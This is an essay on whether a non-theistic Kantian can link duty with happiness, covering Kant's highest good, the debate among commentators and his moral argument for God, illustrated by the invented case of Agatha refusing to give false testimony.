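# Duty and Happiness in Kantian Ethics Without God

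## What does Kant mean by acting well, happiness and a link between them?

Kantian ethics comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that people have duties whether or not fulfilling them makes anyone happier. He thought people can work out what those duties are by reason alone, without relying on religion or feeling. He also thought that someone who acts well becomes worthy of happiness, and he appealed to God and an afterlife to connect acting well with being happy. A non-theistic Kantian accepts his account of duty without relying on belief in God, and so has to ask what happiness, if any, a person who acts well may expect.

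Englert and Chignell start from an invented case in *Kant on The Highest Good and Moral Arguments*. Agatha, whose name comes from the Greek for "good", lives under an authoritarian regime. An official demands that she testify falsely against her neighbour. If she refuses, she and her family will suffer. Agatha does not much like the neighbour, and suspects that the neighbour would betray her in the same position. She still believes that the lie would be wrong, so she refuses, and she and her children suffer as a result.

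In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people press to join in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. They first offer him bribes. Then his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and a prince threatens him with prison and death. Finally his family, facing destitution, beg him to give in, and he still refuses. Kant predicts that the boy will end up wishing to be such a man, "though certainly not in such circumstances". People admire the honest man but would not change places with him, which suggests that he lacks something they want from a life, however good he is.

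### Acting well

Kant builds his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) on the idea of a good will, the only thing he thinks good without qualification. Courage and self-control are usually good, but a cool head makes a villain more dangerous. Wealth, health and even happiness can make people arrogant. A good will differs because its worth does not depend on what it brings about. Kant imagines someone who tries every available means, rather than merely wishing, and through bad luck achieves nothing. He thinks this person's good will would still shine like a jewel. Agatha's refusal may well fail to save her neighbour, since the regime can presumably find another witness, but for Kant that would not reduce its worth.

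Human beings want many things besides doing right, so for them a good will takes the form of duty. They have to do what is right because it is right, whether or not they also feel like it. Kant uses examples to distinguish this motive from others. A shopkeeper charges a child the same price as anyone else, but fair prices are good for trade, so the shopkeeper's honesty is no evidence of a sense of duty. A kind man enjoys helping people, and Kant thinks he deserves praise for it. But Kant finds moral worth in his help only when grief has deadened his sympathy and he makes himself help anyway.

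Kant's examples strip away other motives so that the reader can see duty operating alone. They need not imply that he thinks better of people who dislike helping. Agatha's story works in the same way, because she has no affection for the neighbour and only lying would serve her interests. For Kant, virtue is settled strength of will in doing one's duty because it is one's duty. He calls it "moral disposition militant" because human beings never stop having desires that conflict with duty.

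An action's moral worth therefore depends on the principle on which the person acts, which Kant calls a maxim. One Agatha refuses to commit perjury because it is wrong, while another refuses because she thinks the regime will fall by spring and its successors will prosecute perjurers. They do the same thing on different maxims, and only the first acts from duty.

To sort good maxims from bad, Kant looks for a command that does not depend on what anyone wants. "Do not lie, if you want to keep your good name" is a hypothetical imperative, and a person who stops caring about reputation can ignore it. "Do not lie, even if it would bring you no disgrace" is categorical. Kant thinks that all such commands derive from one basic law, the categorical imperative: act only on maxims that you could will as law for everyone.

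Kant's best-known illustration is a man who needs money and means to borrow it on a promise he knows he cannot keep. His maxim is roughly that when he is short of money, he will promise to repay a loan and then not do it. If everyone acted this way as a matter of course, nobody would believe such promises, and he would gain nothing by making one. He can will the lie for himself but not as a rule for everyone, because it works only while promises to repay are generally believed. Kant observes that people who break a duty want the rule to stand, with an exception for themselves.

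Kant also states the law in terms of humanity, by which he means the capacity to reason and to set oneself ends. A person must treat humanity, in himself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The lender in the example cannot share the purpose of the borrower's action, since the trick succeeds only if he does not see it. (A further version speaks of a kingdom of ends, an ideal union of rational beings under laws that each of them both gives and obeys.)

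Agatha's case fits the universal-law version less neatly than the false promise does. If everyone gave false evidence under threat, courts would stop trusting witnesses, but a regime looking for a pretext might not mind. The humanity version, which Englert and Chignell use, fits her case better. By lying, Agatha would make her neighbour a mere tool for her own safety and for the regime's purposes.

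Kant holds that treating people as ends requires more than not harming them. Because everyone naturally wants to be happy, each person must also, as far as possible, make other people's ends his own. Happiness therefore has a place in Kant's ethics as something people have a duty to promote in others, but the agent's own happiness raises a problem.

### Happiness and flourishing

Kant uses "happiness" to mean something close to getting what one wants, overall and permanently. In the *Groundwork* he describes it as the satisfaction of all a person's inclinations taken together. The *Critique of Practical Reason* defines it both as a rational being's awareness that life is pleasant, without interruption, throughout its existence, and as the condition of someone for whom everything goes according to wish and will. These two definitions do not quite match, because a person can feel content while,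 unknown to him, his plans are collapsing. Kant moves between them without comment. The difference matters little to his argument, so "the lasting satisfaction of a person's desires taken together" is an adequate definition for both.

Two features of happiness, so understood, cause most of the difficulty. First, nobody knows what would make them happy. Wealth may bring worry and envy, knowledge may reveal more clearly the evils one cannot avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. Kant concludes that one would have to be omniscient to know what would make one truly happy. He has some sympathy with the gout sufferer who eats what he likes today, because the pleasure is definite and the happiness of future health is vague. Second, happiness depends on events outside a person's control, such as what the police do after Agatha chooses her maxim.

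Aristotle means something different from Kant by "happiness". Rohlf explains that, for Aristotle, it consists mainly in fully developing and exercising the rational capacities essential to human beings. The *Nicomachean Ethics* describes the human good as "activity of the soul in accord with virtue". "Flourishing" is a less misleading word for this. Someone flourishes to the extent that their life goes well for them, which may depend on good character as well as satisfied desires. An informer who gets everything he wants by betraying his neighbours could be happy in Kant's sense, but an Aristotelian would deny that he is flourishing. Likewise, Agatha's honesty can count towards her flourishing even though it ruins her happiness.

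Scholars dispute how far Kant and Aristotle disagree. Eudaimonism is the view that ethics starts from the agent's own happiness or flourishing, and Kant is famous for rejecting it. Elizondo (2022), in *Kantian Eudaimonism*, argues that once the two meanings of happiness are distinguished, Aristotle is not a eudaimonist in Kant's sense. According to *Kant versus Eudaimonism* (2023), Kant does break with the ancients, but because of his view of human nature rather than a new ranking of values. On either reading, even if Kant is right that duty does not rest on the satisfaction of desire, how duty and flourishing are connected remains an open question.

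### Why duty cannot rest on happiness

Kant rejects the theory that explains duty as the best route to happiness, which everyone wants. He regards one's own happiness as the worst of the foundations for morality that philosophers had drawn from experience. In the *Groundwork*, he says that good conduct and good fortune plainly do not always go together, and that making a man happy, or shrewd about his own advantage, is different from making him good. His main objection is that the theory puts the motives for virtue in the same class as the motives for vice, so that a good person would differ from a bad one only in calculating his own advantage better.

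Kant has a case for this too, and it is nearly the reverse of Agatha's. In it, an acquaintance admits to having borne false witness and defends himself by appealing to what he sees as the sacred duty of looking after his own happiness. He lists what he has gained, explains how carefully he has guarded against discovery, and concludes that he has done a true human duty. Kant expects the listener to laugh in his face or shrink back in disgust. Yet if duty were a matter of personal advantage, the listener would have nothing to object to. One could answer that the perjurer has miscalculated, because his conscience will torment him. Kant replies that conscience torments only someone who already believes he has done wrong, so the torment cannot be what makes the act wrong.

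Different things please different people, so rules for becoming happy can only be advice that holds on average. Duty is a command, so it applies to Agatha whatever she enjoys.

Kant thinks people can keep their claim to happiness, but must disregard it whenever duty is in question. He even says they have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, because poverty and misery tempt people to do wrong.

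The ancient schools, as Kant reads them, tried to remove the problem by making virtue and happiness the same thing. For the Epicurean, "To be conscious that one's maxims lead to happiness is virtue", and for the Stoic, "To be conscious of one's virtue is happiness". If the Epicurean is right, virtue is prudence, and Agatha's refusal looks like a mistake. An Epicurean might object that she could never have enjoyed life after such a betrayal. Kant takes this seriously, and he credits Epicurus with counting disinterested good deeds among the deepest pleasures. But the objection assumes that she already cares about doing right, and it cannot explain why she should come to care.

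Kant thinks the Stoics were right to put virtue first but wrong to suppose that a virtuous person wants nothing else. They pictured the wise man as something like a god, exposed to the evils of life but not subject to them, and Kant remarks that the voice of their own nature could have refuted them. Agatha's wish for her children to be safe, for example, is not a mistake she could reason herself out of.

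Her one comfort is that she need not despise herself. Kant grants this but insists that such consolation is "not even the smallest part" of happiness, since no one would wish for an occasion to need it. That inference seems hasty. No one wishes for an occasion to need a painkiller either, yet the relief is real. The argument does show that the comfort cannot make up for what she has lost. Kant gives a more careful account of a related state, self-contentment, which is the negative satisfaction of knowing that one is not ruled by one's wants. He thinks it resembles happiness and always accompanies the consciousness of virtue, but a person can have it without getting anything she hoped for.

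### Four kinds of link

If virtue and happiness are distinct, they cannot be connected by definition alone. What a moral agent may expect is then a separate question from why she should act morally. Agatha does not refuse in order to be happy later. If she did, Kant would say that her refusal had no moral worth. He had not always been so strict. Englert and Chignell find him writing in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as though moral laws needed promises and threats behind them, a position he clearly rejected four years later. But if Agatha has refused for the right reason, we can still ask what she may look forward to. People who speak of a "link" between acting well and doing well may mean any of four things, and how much she may expect differs greatly among them.

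They may mean a *constitutive link*, in which acting well is itself part of flourishing. If so, from the moment she refuses, Agatha has some of what makes a life go well, and no official can take it from her. Kant's argument against the Stoics does not rule this out, because it concerns happiness in Kant's sense. But the constitutive link brings her no relief and does not help her children.

A *guaranteed link* would give Agatha far more, because acting well would be certain to bring her the happiness it deserves in the end, whatever the regime does to her. Nothing in the ordinary course of events supports such a guarantee. What happens to her depends on natural causes and on who has the power to use them, and Kant points out that neither varies with the goodness of her will. So he looks beyond nature for the link he wants in the highest good, his name for the complete good that joins virtue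 with happiness.

A *general tendency* is a weaker link, on which acting well usually, but not always, leaves the agent better off. Kant accepts something like this. The shopkeeper's honest prices attract customers, and Kant thinks that a clear-headed Epicurean seeking the greatest advantage in life would choose moral conduct. This helps Agatha very little, because she is one of the exceptions. At most, she can say that honesty served her well until the official came to the door. A tendency that holds among people who trade and keep promises in peacetime may fail altogether where the state punishes honesty.

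The remaining link, *permitted hope*, answers Kant's question "What may I hope?" Englert and Chignell stress that this is a hope for happiness, and that a person has grounds for it only to the extent that his conduct has made him worthy of happiness. Agatha meets this condition about as well as anyone could. She can hope for happiness without being certain of it, but on Englert and Chignell's account a rational hope needs some explanation of how the thing hoped for is possible. Kant's explanation involves God. Aksoy (2024) locates the role of faith in Kant's scheme in the distribution of happiness, which fits Kant's own denial that obligation rests on God's existence. A non-theist can therefore leave Agatha's duty unchanged, but to preserve her hope must find another explanation of how the happiness could come about.

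## Why does Kant say the complete good must include happiness?

Agatha has a good will, the one thing Kant thinks good without qualification, but she is miserable. Kant thinks no less of her for that, but he does think something good is missing. He can hold both views because the *Critique of Practical Reason* distinguishes two meanings of "the highest good". The *supreme* good is the one whose goodness depends on no further condition. The *complete* good is a whole that is not part of a larger whole of the same kind. Virtue is the supreme good, but not the complete good, because human beings also need happiness.

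In Kant's complete good, happiness is subordinate to virtue. Happiness always pleases the person who has it, but Kant counts it as good only if that person has behaved morally, which is why he describes virtue as worthiness to be happy. Similarly, Barney points out in *The Inner Voice* that Plato thought only a wise person could really benefit from natural goods.

Kant thinks reason seeks completeness, so when something depends on a condition, reason looks for that condition and keeps going until it reaches something unconditioned. Dyck and Allore (2024), in *Reason and the Idea of the Highest Good*, apply this to wants. Someone's wish to drink heavily at a party may give way to a wish to keep colleagues' respect, which other wants may limit in turn. Reason can look for a condition that depends on nothing else, or for the whole collection of conditions, which has nothing outside it to depend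 on. Dyck and Allore argue that reason arrives in this way at two ideas, virtue and an ideal of happiness, and then combines them. If they are right, the idea of happiness comes from reason itself rather than from a late concession to human weakness. But this explains only why reason forms the idea, and Kant still has to show that happiness is good as well as wanted.

### The all-powerful will

Kant argues in a single sentence that the complete good must include happiness. He says that a perfectly rational being with unlimited power could not consistently will that someone who needs and deserves happiness go without it. He imagines this being only "for the sake of experiment", so a reader who does not believe in God can follow the argument.

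Agatha's friends may leave her in misery because they cannot stop the police, but the being has the power to stop them and so lacks that excuse. Its impartiality matters because Agatha would naturally say that her own happiness is important, whereas Kant wants the judgment of a reason that has no favourites and regards persons in general as ends in themselves. It seems that such a being would help Agatha if helping required no sacrifice, and that a world in which she stays miserable is not as good as it could be.

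Kant says that a person who has both virtue and happiness possesses the highest good, but that the highest good of a possible *world* is happiness distributed "in exact proportion to morality". The thought experiment does not establish this proportion, because it supports making Agatha happy but does not address the official who threatened her. To cover his case, Kant needs a second argument, which Englert and Chignell find in the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that an impartial spectator can never be pleased to see someone with no trace of a good will prosper without interruption. Even together, the two arguments show only that the good should be happy and the wicked should not prosper endlessly, not that happiness should be exactly proportional to morality.

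The premise also has a difficulty, because the official can reason and set himself ends as well as Agatha can, which makes him an end in himself too. A being that cared about persons for that reason might want him to be happy as well, once he had stopped threatening people.

### Aiming at happiness without acting for its sake

If Agatha's refusal has moral worth only because she acts from duty, it may seem odd to tell her that happiness is part of her aim. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that Kant had covertly allowed a reward into his ethics. As Marina reports the charge in *Making Sense of Kant's Highest Good*, the moral person still secretly desires happiness.

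Kant replies by distinguishing what a will aims at from what determines it. Every action has an aim. Agatha aims to keep her neighbour from a false accusation, and duty gave her this aim. Kant thinks the same holds for the highest good, which is the aim of all moral action taken together. The moral law comes first and determines what is worth aiming at. If people started with an attractive object and derived their principles from it, their wills would take their law from something other than their own reason, which Kant calls heteronomy. He even allows the thought of the highest good to move a person to act, because this thought already contains the moral law as its leading condition.

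*Two Conceptions of the Highest Good in Kant* (Reath, 1988) describes a test that Kant added later. A moral person would want happiness to match virtue even without knowing how virtuous he himself was, and so at the risk of "paying in his own person a heavy price in happiness". Similarly, a student can favour strict marking before the results come out, but would have no reason to if he cared only about his own grade. The test shows that someone can want the highest good unselfishly, but not that everyone who wants it does so unselfishly. A man sure of his own merit might want it because he expects to be rewarded. Kant answers that people who behave well for the sake of later happiness do not become worthy of it, so behaving well for that reason is self-defeating.

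Schopenhauer's objection therefore fails, at least against Kant's considered view. But an unselfish aim can still be the wrong one, so Kant's defenders also have to explain why happiness is part of the good.

### What makes happiness good?

Englert and Chignell set out three explanations from recent commentators. Mark Johnston appeals to fairness. If everyone were moral but unhappy, the result would be what Englert and Chignell call a kingdom of "distraught ends". Johnston thinks that a match between virtue and happiness is valuable in itself, and that people respond to this value whenever injustice disgusts them, as when Agatha suffers while the informer down the street moves into a larger flat.

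The feeling is real, but it may be a reaction to the informer's betraying someone to get his flat. One can object to that without holding any view about how happy he should be overall. A better test would be an informer who is happy for innocent reasons, such as that he loves gardening and his roses are doing well. Some people resent even that happiness, but far fewer do, and with less confidence. Englert and Chignell raise the different problem that Johnston treats the match between virtue and happiness as itself good, while Kant seems to think that only virtue is unconditionally good.

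*The Concept of the Highest Good in Kant's Moral Theory* (Engstrom 1992) avoids this by deriving the goodness of happiness from morality. As Englert and Chignell explain the argument, people who pursue their own happiness not only want it but also claim that it is good. For Kant, justifying this claim means connecting it with a good will, so they must pursue happiness on maxims that any rational will could adopt. Agatha's wish to keep her children safe meets this condition if she pursues it honestly, but not if she commits perjury. When she keeps self-love subordinate to the moral law, the happiness that results is objectively good and belongs in the complete good.

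This explanation is more Kantian than Johnston's, and it accounts well for the conditional place of happiness. Engstrom also intends it to show why happiness should be in proportion to virtue, but it seems less secure there. The condition seems to apply to individual maxims. The informer acts on a decent maxim when he grows his roses, so the happiness he gets from them should meet the condition, whatever he did to his neighbours. To rule that happiness out, Engstrom needs the further claim that a bad character spoils even innocent pleasures.

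Ralf Bader holds that virtue sets a "ceiling" on how much of a person's happiness is good. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score both virtue and happiness out of ten. If Agatha scores eight for virtue, her happiness is good up to eight, and a ninth point would add nothing of value. If the official scores two for virtue, any happiness he has above two has no value.

Bader's ceiling limits the reasons people have for pursuing happiness at all. Everyone, including the official, has reason to pursue the official's happiness up to two points and no reason to pursue it further. Someone who rewards people according to their deserts, by contrast, works out that the official deserves two points and then tries to ensure that he ends up with two, which may involve taking some away. Bader's ceiling does not by itself require anyone to make him less happy.

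Even so, the ceiling has strange results. Suppose the official is enjoying life more than his character warrants and then gets a toothache. If his happiness above two has no value, a dentist would seem to have no reason to treat him except the fee. But Fugate (2022), in *Problems with the Highest Good*, observes that when Kant explains the duty of beneficence, he never makes worthiness a condition of receiving help, and seems to think that need is enough. Bader could answer that the duty to help has some other basis than the value of happiness, but then the ceiling would not apply to much of our moral concern for people's welfare. Fugate's own objection is that Bader's necessary connection makes happiness certain to follow from virtue, like wages. Kant denies this, because someone who has only done his duty cannot claim a reward for it.

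Kleingeld, in *Kant on 'Good', the Good, and the Duty to Promote the Highest Good* (2016), gives another explanation that does not rely on desert. It starts from Kant's claim that people have a duty to promote one another's happiness. If everyone did their duty, they would all be working for one another's happiness. The happiness of all is then part of what moral action aims to bring about, which makes it morally good as well as pleasant. Kleingeld restricts this account to what Kant calls a moral world, in which everyone is virtuous, and leaves the proportion between one person's virtue and happiness for separate treatment.

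Fugate doubts that the duty of beneficence can explain why the highest good includes happiness. Fugate reads the duty as requiring people to relieve serious need, not to make others positively happy, and notes that Kant repeatedly describes the happiness in the highest good as one's *own*. Kleingeld can answer the point about one's own happiness, since in a world of mutual help others have a duty to promote each person's happiness. As for the limits of the duty, Kant lists the happiness of others among the ends that people have a duty to adopt, though how much he expects them to do about it is open to dispute. Of these explanations, Kleingeld's adds the least to Kant's ordinary list of duties.

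### Does the highest good add anything to the moral law?

Suppose Agatha has refused to lie, and someone tells her that she also has a duty to promote the highest good. It is hard to see what she should do next. Lewis White Beck objected in his 1960 commentary on Kant's second *Critique* that a person can promote the highest good only by acting from the moral law, so the supposed duty adds nothing to the duties people already have. In "The Unimportance of Kant's Highest Good" (1979), Thomas Auxter thought Kant had added the concept from outside morality, mainly to serve religious purposes, which might explain why Kant kept it even though it adds no duties.

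John Silber defended Kant by distinguishing two roles for the highest good. According to Marina's summary, the highest good in its full form lies beyond human power, and people use it to judge the limits of what they can do. In its more modest form, it specifies their actual obligations. Silber also thought that the highest good gives content to a moral law that would otherwise be purely formal. Reath objects that if the categorical imperative had no content of its own, no final end could follow from it either. He thinks that the law already gives people ends, such as improving their own character and making others happy, and that the highest good orders these ends and presents them as a whole.

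Kleingeld explains how this could matter with an analogy. An employee must do whatever her boss says. The boss tells her to make two wheels, then to weld one tube to another at an odd angle. At first she could be making a trailer or a piece of modern art, but when she has the whole list, she sees that she is building a bicycle. This adds no new tasks, but it changes how she understands the old ones. Similarly, Kant wrote that the highest good "does not increase the number of morality's duties" but gives them a common point of reference.

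The bicycle comparison also shows why the connection between duties and the highest good cannot be accidental. If the people Kleingeld helps happen to send flowers afterwards, that does not give Kleingeld a duty to make people send flowers. But the tasks amount to the bicycle, just as everyone's duties amount to the highest good when everyone performs them successfully.

Beck is therefore right that the highest good adds no item to the list. Whether it changes anyone's conduct depends on how complete the list is. An employee with exact instructions for every weld can finish the bicycle without knowing what it is. Moral agents do not have such instructions. They have to decide whom to help, how much, and which of several decent projects to join, and for those decisions it is useful to know what the whole is supposed to look like. In Agatha's kitchen, with the official waiting for an answer,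 it makes no difference. Reath, for his part, concedes that Beck's objection succeeds against one version of the highest good, in which God hands out the happiness in another world, because that leaves people nothing to do except be good. (His alternative, a goal that people pursue together in this world, needs a fuller discussion of its own.)

### Who is to judge what people deserve?

Anyone who wanted to give people happiness in proportion to their virtue would have to know how virtuous they are. Of the two Agathas who refuse to lie, one acts from duty and the other from fear of prosecution. They deserve different amounts of happiness, but their neighbours cannot tell which is which. Kant thinks human motives are inscrutable, and commentators such as Jeffrie Murphy have concluded that people could not aim at proportionality even if they wanted to.

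Reath thinks they should not want to. Even with perfect information, it would not be one person's business to judge another in this way. Ethics should be about how to act, and a neighbour who adjusted her kindness to her estimate of everyone's character would be acting badly. Fugate argues that an *exact* proportion requires withholding happiness from some people as well as giving it to others, yet Kant recognises no general duty to refuse help or to punish. Only a judge has a duty to punish, and a judge sentences people for what they have done.

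Reath also asks where Kant gets the principle that happiness should match virtue. Kant never derives it from the moral law, and he cannot accept it as independent of that law, because he holds that practical reason is subject to no moral standard except its own. Defenders such as Engstrom and Bader try to supply the missing derivation, but doubts about their arguments leave Reath's challenge unresolved.

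Reath would replace proportionality with a simpler combination of everyone's moral perfection and the satisfaction of everyone's morally permissible ends. The moral condition then applies to ends rather than people, so the informer's wish to see his daughter married counts in full, but his wish for the neighbour's flat does not count at all. Kleingeld objects that calling an end permissible only means that morality does not forbid it, which does not explain why anyone should have a duty to promote it. The criticism is fair, but the duty to promote other people's happiness supplies that explanation, so the two accounts work better together than Reath's does alone.

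O'Connell (2012), in *Happiness Proportioned to Virtue*, defends proportionality against Reath by distinguishing a principle for evaluating the world from an object that people try to bring about. One may judge that things have gone badly when the official dines well and Agatha goes hungry, without taking it upon oneself to correct it. People can try to increase both virtue and happiness, and keep proportionality as the standard for judging a finished world. This answers the worry about meddling neighbours, but it does not explain where the standard comes from, and Reath's question applies to standards of evaluation as much as to rules of conduct.

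The more virtuous we assume people to be, the less the disagreement matters. In *Kant as a Carpenter of Reason*, Englert holds that in the true highest good everyone eventually reaches moral perfection and the happiness that goes with it. Distributing happiness in proportion to virtue would then make everyone completely happy. Fugate disagrees because Kant thinks that punishing the wicked is itself good and that nobody's virtue is guaranteed. Englert's version also requires an afterlife in which people can keep improving. Without one, proportionality has to apply to people of mixed character, and it harms some of them.

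### Where the debate stands

Fugate wrote in 2022 that scholars were further than ever from agreeing even on whether Kant has one conception of the highest good or several. Two books have since tried to reframe the debate. In *The Reality of the Ideal* (2025), Englert argues that the highest good matters chiefly for contemplation and only indirectly for action, and that most readers have looked for its importance in the wrong place. On this view, people compare the imperfect world with a perfect one when they judge whether someone has made moral progress and when they try to fit together their beliefs about nature and morality. In effect, Englert accepts Beck's point about duties but denies that it settles anything.

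In the review *Alexander T. Englert, The Reality of the Ideal*, Vesentini (2026) finds this promising but questions what Englert builds on it. Englert thinks that people can notice moral shortcomings only if they have some direct intellectual grasp of the ideal they are comparing things with. Kant denied that humans have any such power, and Englert himself calls the proposal a "minor heresy". Vesentini suggests that standards of reason might be enough for people to notice these shortcomings. That seems likely, since people can tell that a wall is crooked without having intuited a perfect one.

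The other book, Lawrence Pasternack's *Kant's Highest Good*, also from 2025, traces the prevailing interpretations to a few early mistakes about what the highest good is, according to the announcement on the philosophy site hegelpd. So secular Kantians still have no agreed reading to adopt.

The part of Kant's view that survives these disputes is fairly modest. People need happiness, and a moral agent has a duty to care about other people's happiness, provided their ends are permissible. She may also pursue her own within the limits of duty. None of this depends on God. A secular Kantian who gave up these claims would be left with something close to the Stoic position that Kant rejected, on which a virtuous person such as Agatha has nothing left to want.

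Proportionality is optional. Someone who keeps it as a standard of evaluation can say that something is wrong with the world when an informer is happier than Agatha, but must then regret that he has his roses as well as his flat, and must still explain to Reath why. Without it, they can object only to what the informer took and what the regime did. Either way, they can say that Agatha and her children should not be suffering, and that anyone able to help them has a reason to do so.

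## How does Kant argue from duty to God, and where can a non-theist resist?

Kant thinks that Agatha ought to care about a world in which virtuous people are happy. He also thinks that she cannot bring such a world about, and that something would be wrong with this duty if such a world could never come about. His argument for God starts from this difficulty. It moves from what people ought to do to what they may accept about the universe, whereas a more familiar religious view derives people's duties from God's commands.

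### The antinomy

For Kant, an antinomy is a conflict that arises when reason follows its own principles. The antinomy in the *Critique of Practical Reason* concerns how virtue and happiness could belong together. Kant argues, against the Stoics and Epicureans, that they are different things. So if they necessarily go together in the highest good, one must cause the other, but neither seems likely to do so.

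Kant says it is absolutely impossible for the desire for happiness to make people virtuous, since virtue means acting from duty. He also sees no reason to expect that virtue will necessarily make people happy in this world, however strictly they do their duty. What happens to people depends on natural causes and on who has the power to use them. An honest man's house will still flood if he builds it on a flood plain, and a burglar can succeed through skill, so happiness need not match virtue.

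Kant holds that the moral law commands people to promote the highest good, whether or not they happen to want it, so its impossibility would be more than sad. If the highest good is impossible, he concludes, then the law has "vain imaginary ends" and must itself be false. Agatha, who ruined her family to do her duty, would then have had no such duty.

Kant resolves the antinomy with a doctrine from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He holds that the world we experience in space and time is the world as it appears to us, and that the same beings may also exist in a way nobody can experience. He had already used this distinction to defend the possibility of free will. An action can have natural causes as an event in the world of appearances and still be free when we regard the agent as a being outside time. Similarly, the claim that virtue produces happiness is false if rational beings exist only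 in the natural world, but if they also exist outside it, virtue might lead to happiness indirectly, through an intelligent author of nature.

So far Kant has shown only that he cannot rule out the highest good. He still needs a positive reason to accept what would make it possible.

### Immortality and God

Kant calls freedom, immortality and the existence of God postulates. A postulate is a claim that nobody can know to be true but that he thinks moral agents must accept for practical purposes.

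Kant's argument for immortality starts from virtue. The moral law requires a person's will to agree with it completely. Kant calls this holiness, and no human being achieves it at any moment of life. Agatha refused the official, but presumably she was tempted and would be again. Since the law still requires holiness, Kant thinks people can satisfy it only by making progress for ever, so they must exist for ever as the same persons. God, who is not subject to time, sees this endless progress as a whole.

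Endless progress towards holiness never reaches it, so eternal life does not help if the moral law requires us to become holy. If the law requires only a firm resolution to keep improving, a person can form one at any time in this life, and Paul Guyer has argued that no future life is then necessary. Henry Allison called the whole argument "artificial in the extreme".

Pasternack (2024), in *The Postulate of Immortality in the Critique of Practical Reason (and Beyond)*, grants Guyer's point about resolution but thinks the critics have mistaken what the afterlife is for. On his reading, Kant needs it chiefly as the place where God distributes happiness. God judges whether a person's resolve is firm enough to last through eternity, and gives those who pass a perfect happiness that Kant says nobody can reach in this world. This interpretation makes Kant more consistent across his books, but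 it leaves immortality without an independent argument, so if the case for a God who distributes happiness fails, the case for an afterlife fails too.

Kant argues for God from the fact that happiness, in his sense, depends on nature as well as on the person. Agatha did not make nature and cannot make it fit her ends. The moral law binds her whether or not nature fits them, so the law gives her no reason to expect that nature will. Yet she ought to promote the highest good, which must therefore be possible. Kant infers that nature has a cause distinct from itself that can make happiness correspond to morality. Because this cause has to respond to people's inner character as well as their actions, it must have understanding and will, and so it is God.

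Kant thinks we can also infer from this argument what God is like. A being that gives people the happiness they are worthy of must know their motives completely and have power over everything that affects them. He considers this an advantage over the argument from design, because the order people find in their small part of nature might suggest a wise and powerful author but could not show that author to be all-wise or all-powerful.

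In outline, the argument is:

1. People ought to promote the highest good.
2. What people ought to promote must be possible.
3. Only God makes the highest good possible.
4. So people may accept, for practical purposes, that God exists.

The second premise is a version of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. People mostly use it to excuse someone, such as a lifeguard who failed to rescue a swimmer because he was unconscious. Kant instead takes the duty as certain and infers that whatever it requires is possible. Englert and Chignell put this step more cautiously, saying that the duty morally justifies a person in firmly accepting the possibility. They also explain that the highest good must be practically possible, meaning that free action could bring it about, if necessary with God's help. It is not enough for the idea to be free of contradiction,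 since the idea of a minotaur is too.

### Accepting what nobody can know

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that nobody can know that God exists. If he knew that the premises of his argument from duty were true, he would have that knowledge, so he claims less than knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant recognises three legitimate ways of holding something to be true: knowledge, opinion and faith. Knowledge and opinion rest on experience or theoretical argument, while faith rests on what practical reason needs.

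Kant explains the difference by contrasting a hypothesis with a postulate. Someone who infers a designer from the order in nature has a hypothesis. He is trying to satisfy his curiosity, and since many causes might produce the same effect, his hypothesis can never be more than the most reasonable opinion. Someone has a postulate if he accepts that God exists because duty gives him an aim that only God could make possible. The postulate does not help him explain anything in nature, and he learns nothing from it about what God is like apart from morality.

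He has no duty to accept it, either. Kant writes that "a faith that is commanded is nonsense", and the duty is only to pursue the highest good. Acceptance is voluntary and may waver at times even in good people. Kant has the righteous man declare "I will that there be a God", which is odd because willing that God exists does not affect whether he does.

Kant even thinks people are better off without proof. If they could always see God and eternity, they would keep the moral law, but mostly from fear. He compares their conduct to a puppet show, where the figures gesture well but have no life in them. If Agatha could see God watching, she would refuse the official mostly from fear, much as other people obey him from fear.

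In *Kant's Moral Religion* (1970), which Englert and Chignell discuss, Allen Wood gave an influential account of what goes wrong if someone does not accept the postulate. Wood thinks it makes no sense to pursue something one believes to be impossible, just as it makes no sense to pack for a holiday one believes the airline has cancelled. If Agatha thinks the highest good is impossible, then by her own beliefs she should give up both the pursuit and her "obedience to the moral law". Wood means "should" in a logical sense, not a moral one. On this reading, an unbelieving Agatha is not wicked, but her good conduct is irrational given her beliefs.

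Agatha could remove the inconsistency, however, either by accepting that God exists or by deciding that she was aiming at something else. If she refused in order to keep her neighbour from a false accusation, she at least succeeded in not making one herself, and that success doesn't depend on any belief about God. Wood's reading therefore works only if the moral law requires her to aim at the highest good, so that she cannot give up that aim and still obey the law.

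### Is there really a duty to promote it?

Kahn, in *On the Philosophical Incoherence of a Duty to Promote the Highest Good*, argues that there cannot be a duty to promote the highest good. Kahn divides the highest good into the agent's own moral perfection, everyone else's moral perfection, the agent's own happiness, everyone else's happiness, and the causal connection that makes the happiness result from the virtue. By definition, a morally perfect person has done everything that morality commands. But the highest good contains her moral perfection and four other things. A duty to promote it would therefore be a duty to do more than everything duty requires, which is incoherent. Giving the agent more power would not remove the problem, because it does not depend on human weakness.

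This seems to prove too much. Suppose Agatha has promised to mend her neighbour's roof. The object of her duty is a sound roof, which is not part of her moral perfection, although keeping her promise is. A morally perfect person has fulfilled all her duties, but those can include duties to bring about things outside herself.

Kahn has a better argument about two of the components. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant denies that people can have a duty to pursue their own happiness, which they want anyway, or to make other people morally perfect. So even if Agatha did her whole duty with complete success, the result would not be the highest good.

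Kleingeld's account adds up everyone's duties instead of one person's, but Kahn argues that even if everyone fulfils their duties, some virtuous people could still be unhappy. He imagines a world of ten virtuous people. Kant allows people to do more for those they are close to, so all ten could fulfil the duty to help others while two of them, who have chosen to live as hermits, remain unhappy. The highest good also requires Agatha's happiness to come from her own virtue, whereas in Kleingeld's world it comes from other people's. Kahn borrows an example from Barney in which a student wants her good paper to earn an A. She gets the A, then finds out that the professor assigns grades by rolling dice, so her paper did not earn it.

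Kahn's examples show that universal good conduct would not guarantee the highest good, but they don't rule out a duty to contribute to it. A cellist can have a duty to contribute to a quartet even though she cannot play the viola part or make the violinists turn up. Similarly, Agatha can work on her own character and help other people without being responsible for achieving the highest good as a whole. If the first premise means only that we have a duty to contribute, it is true, and a non-theist can accept it because it requires nothing beyond Kant's ordinary duties.

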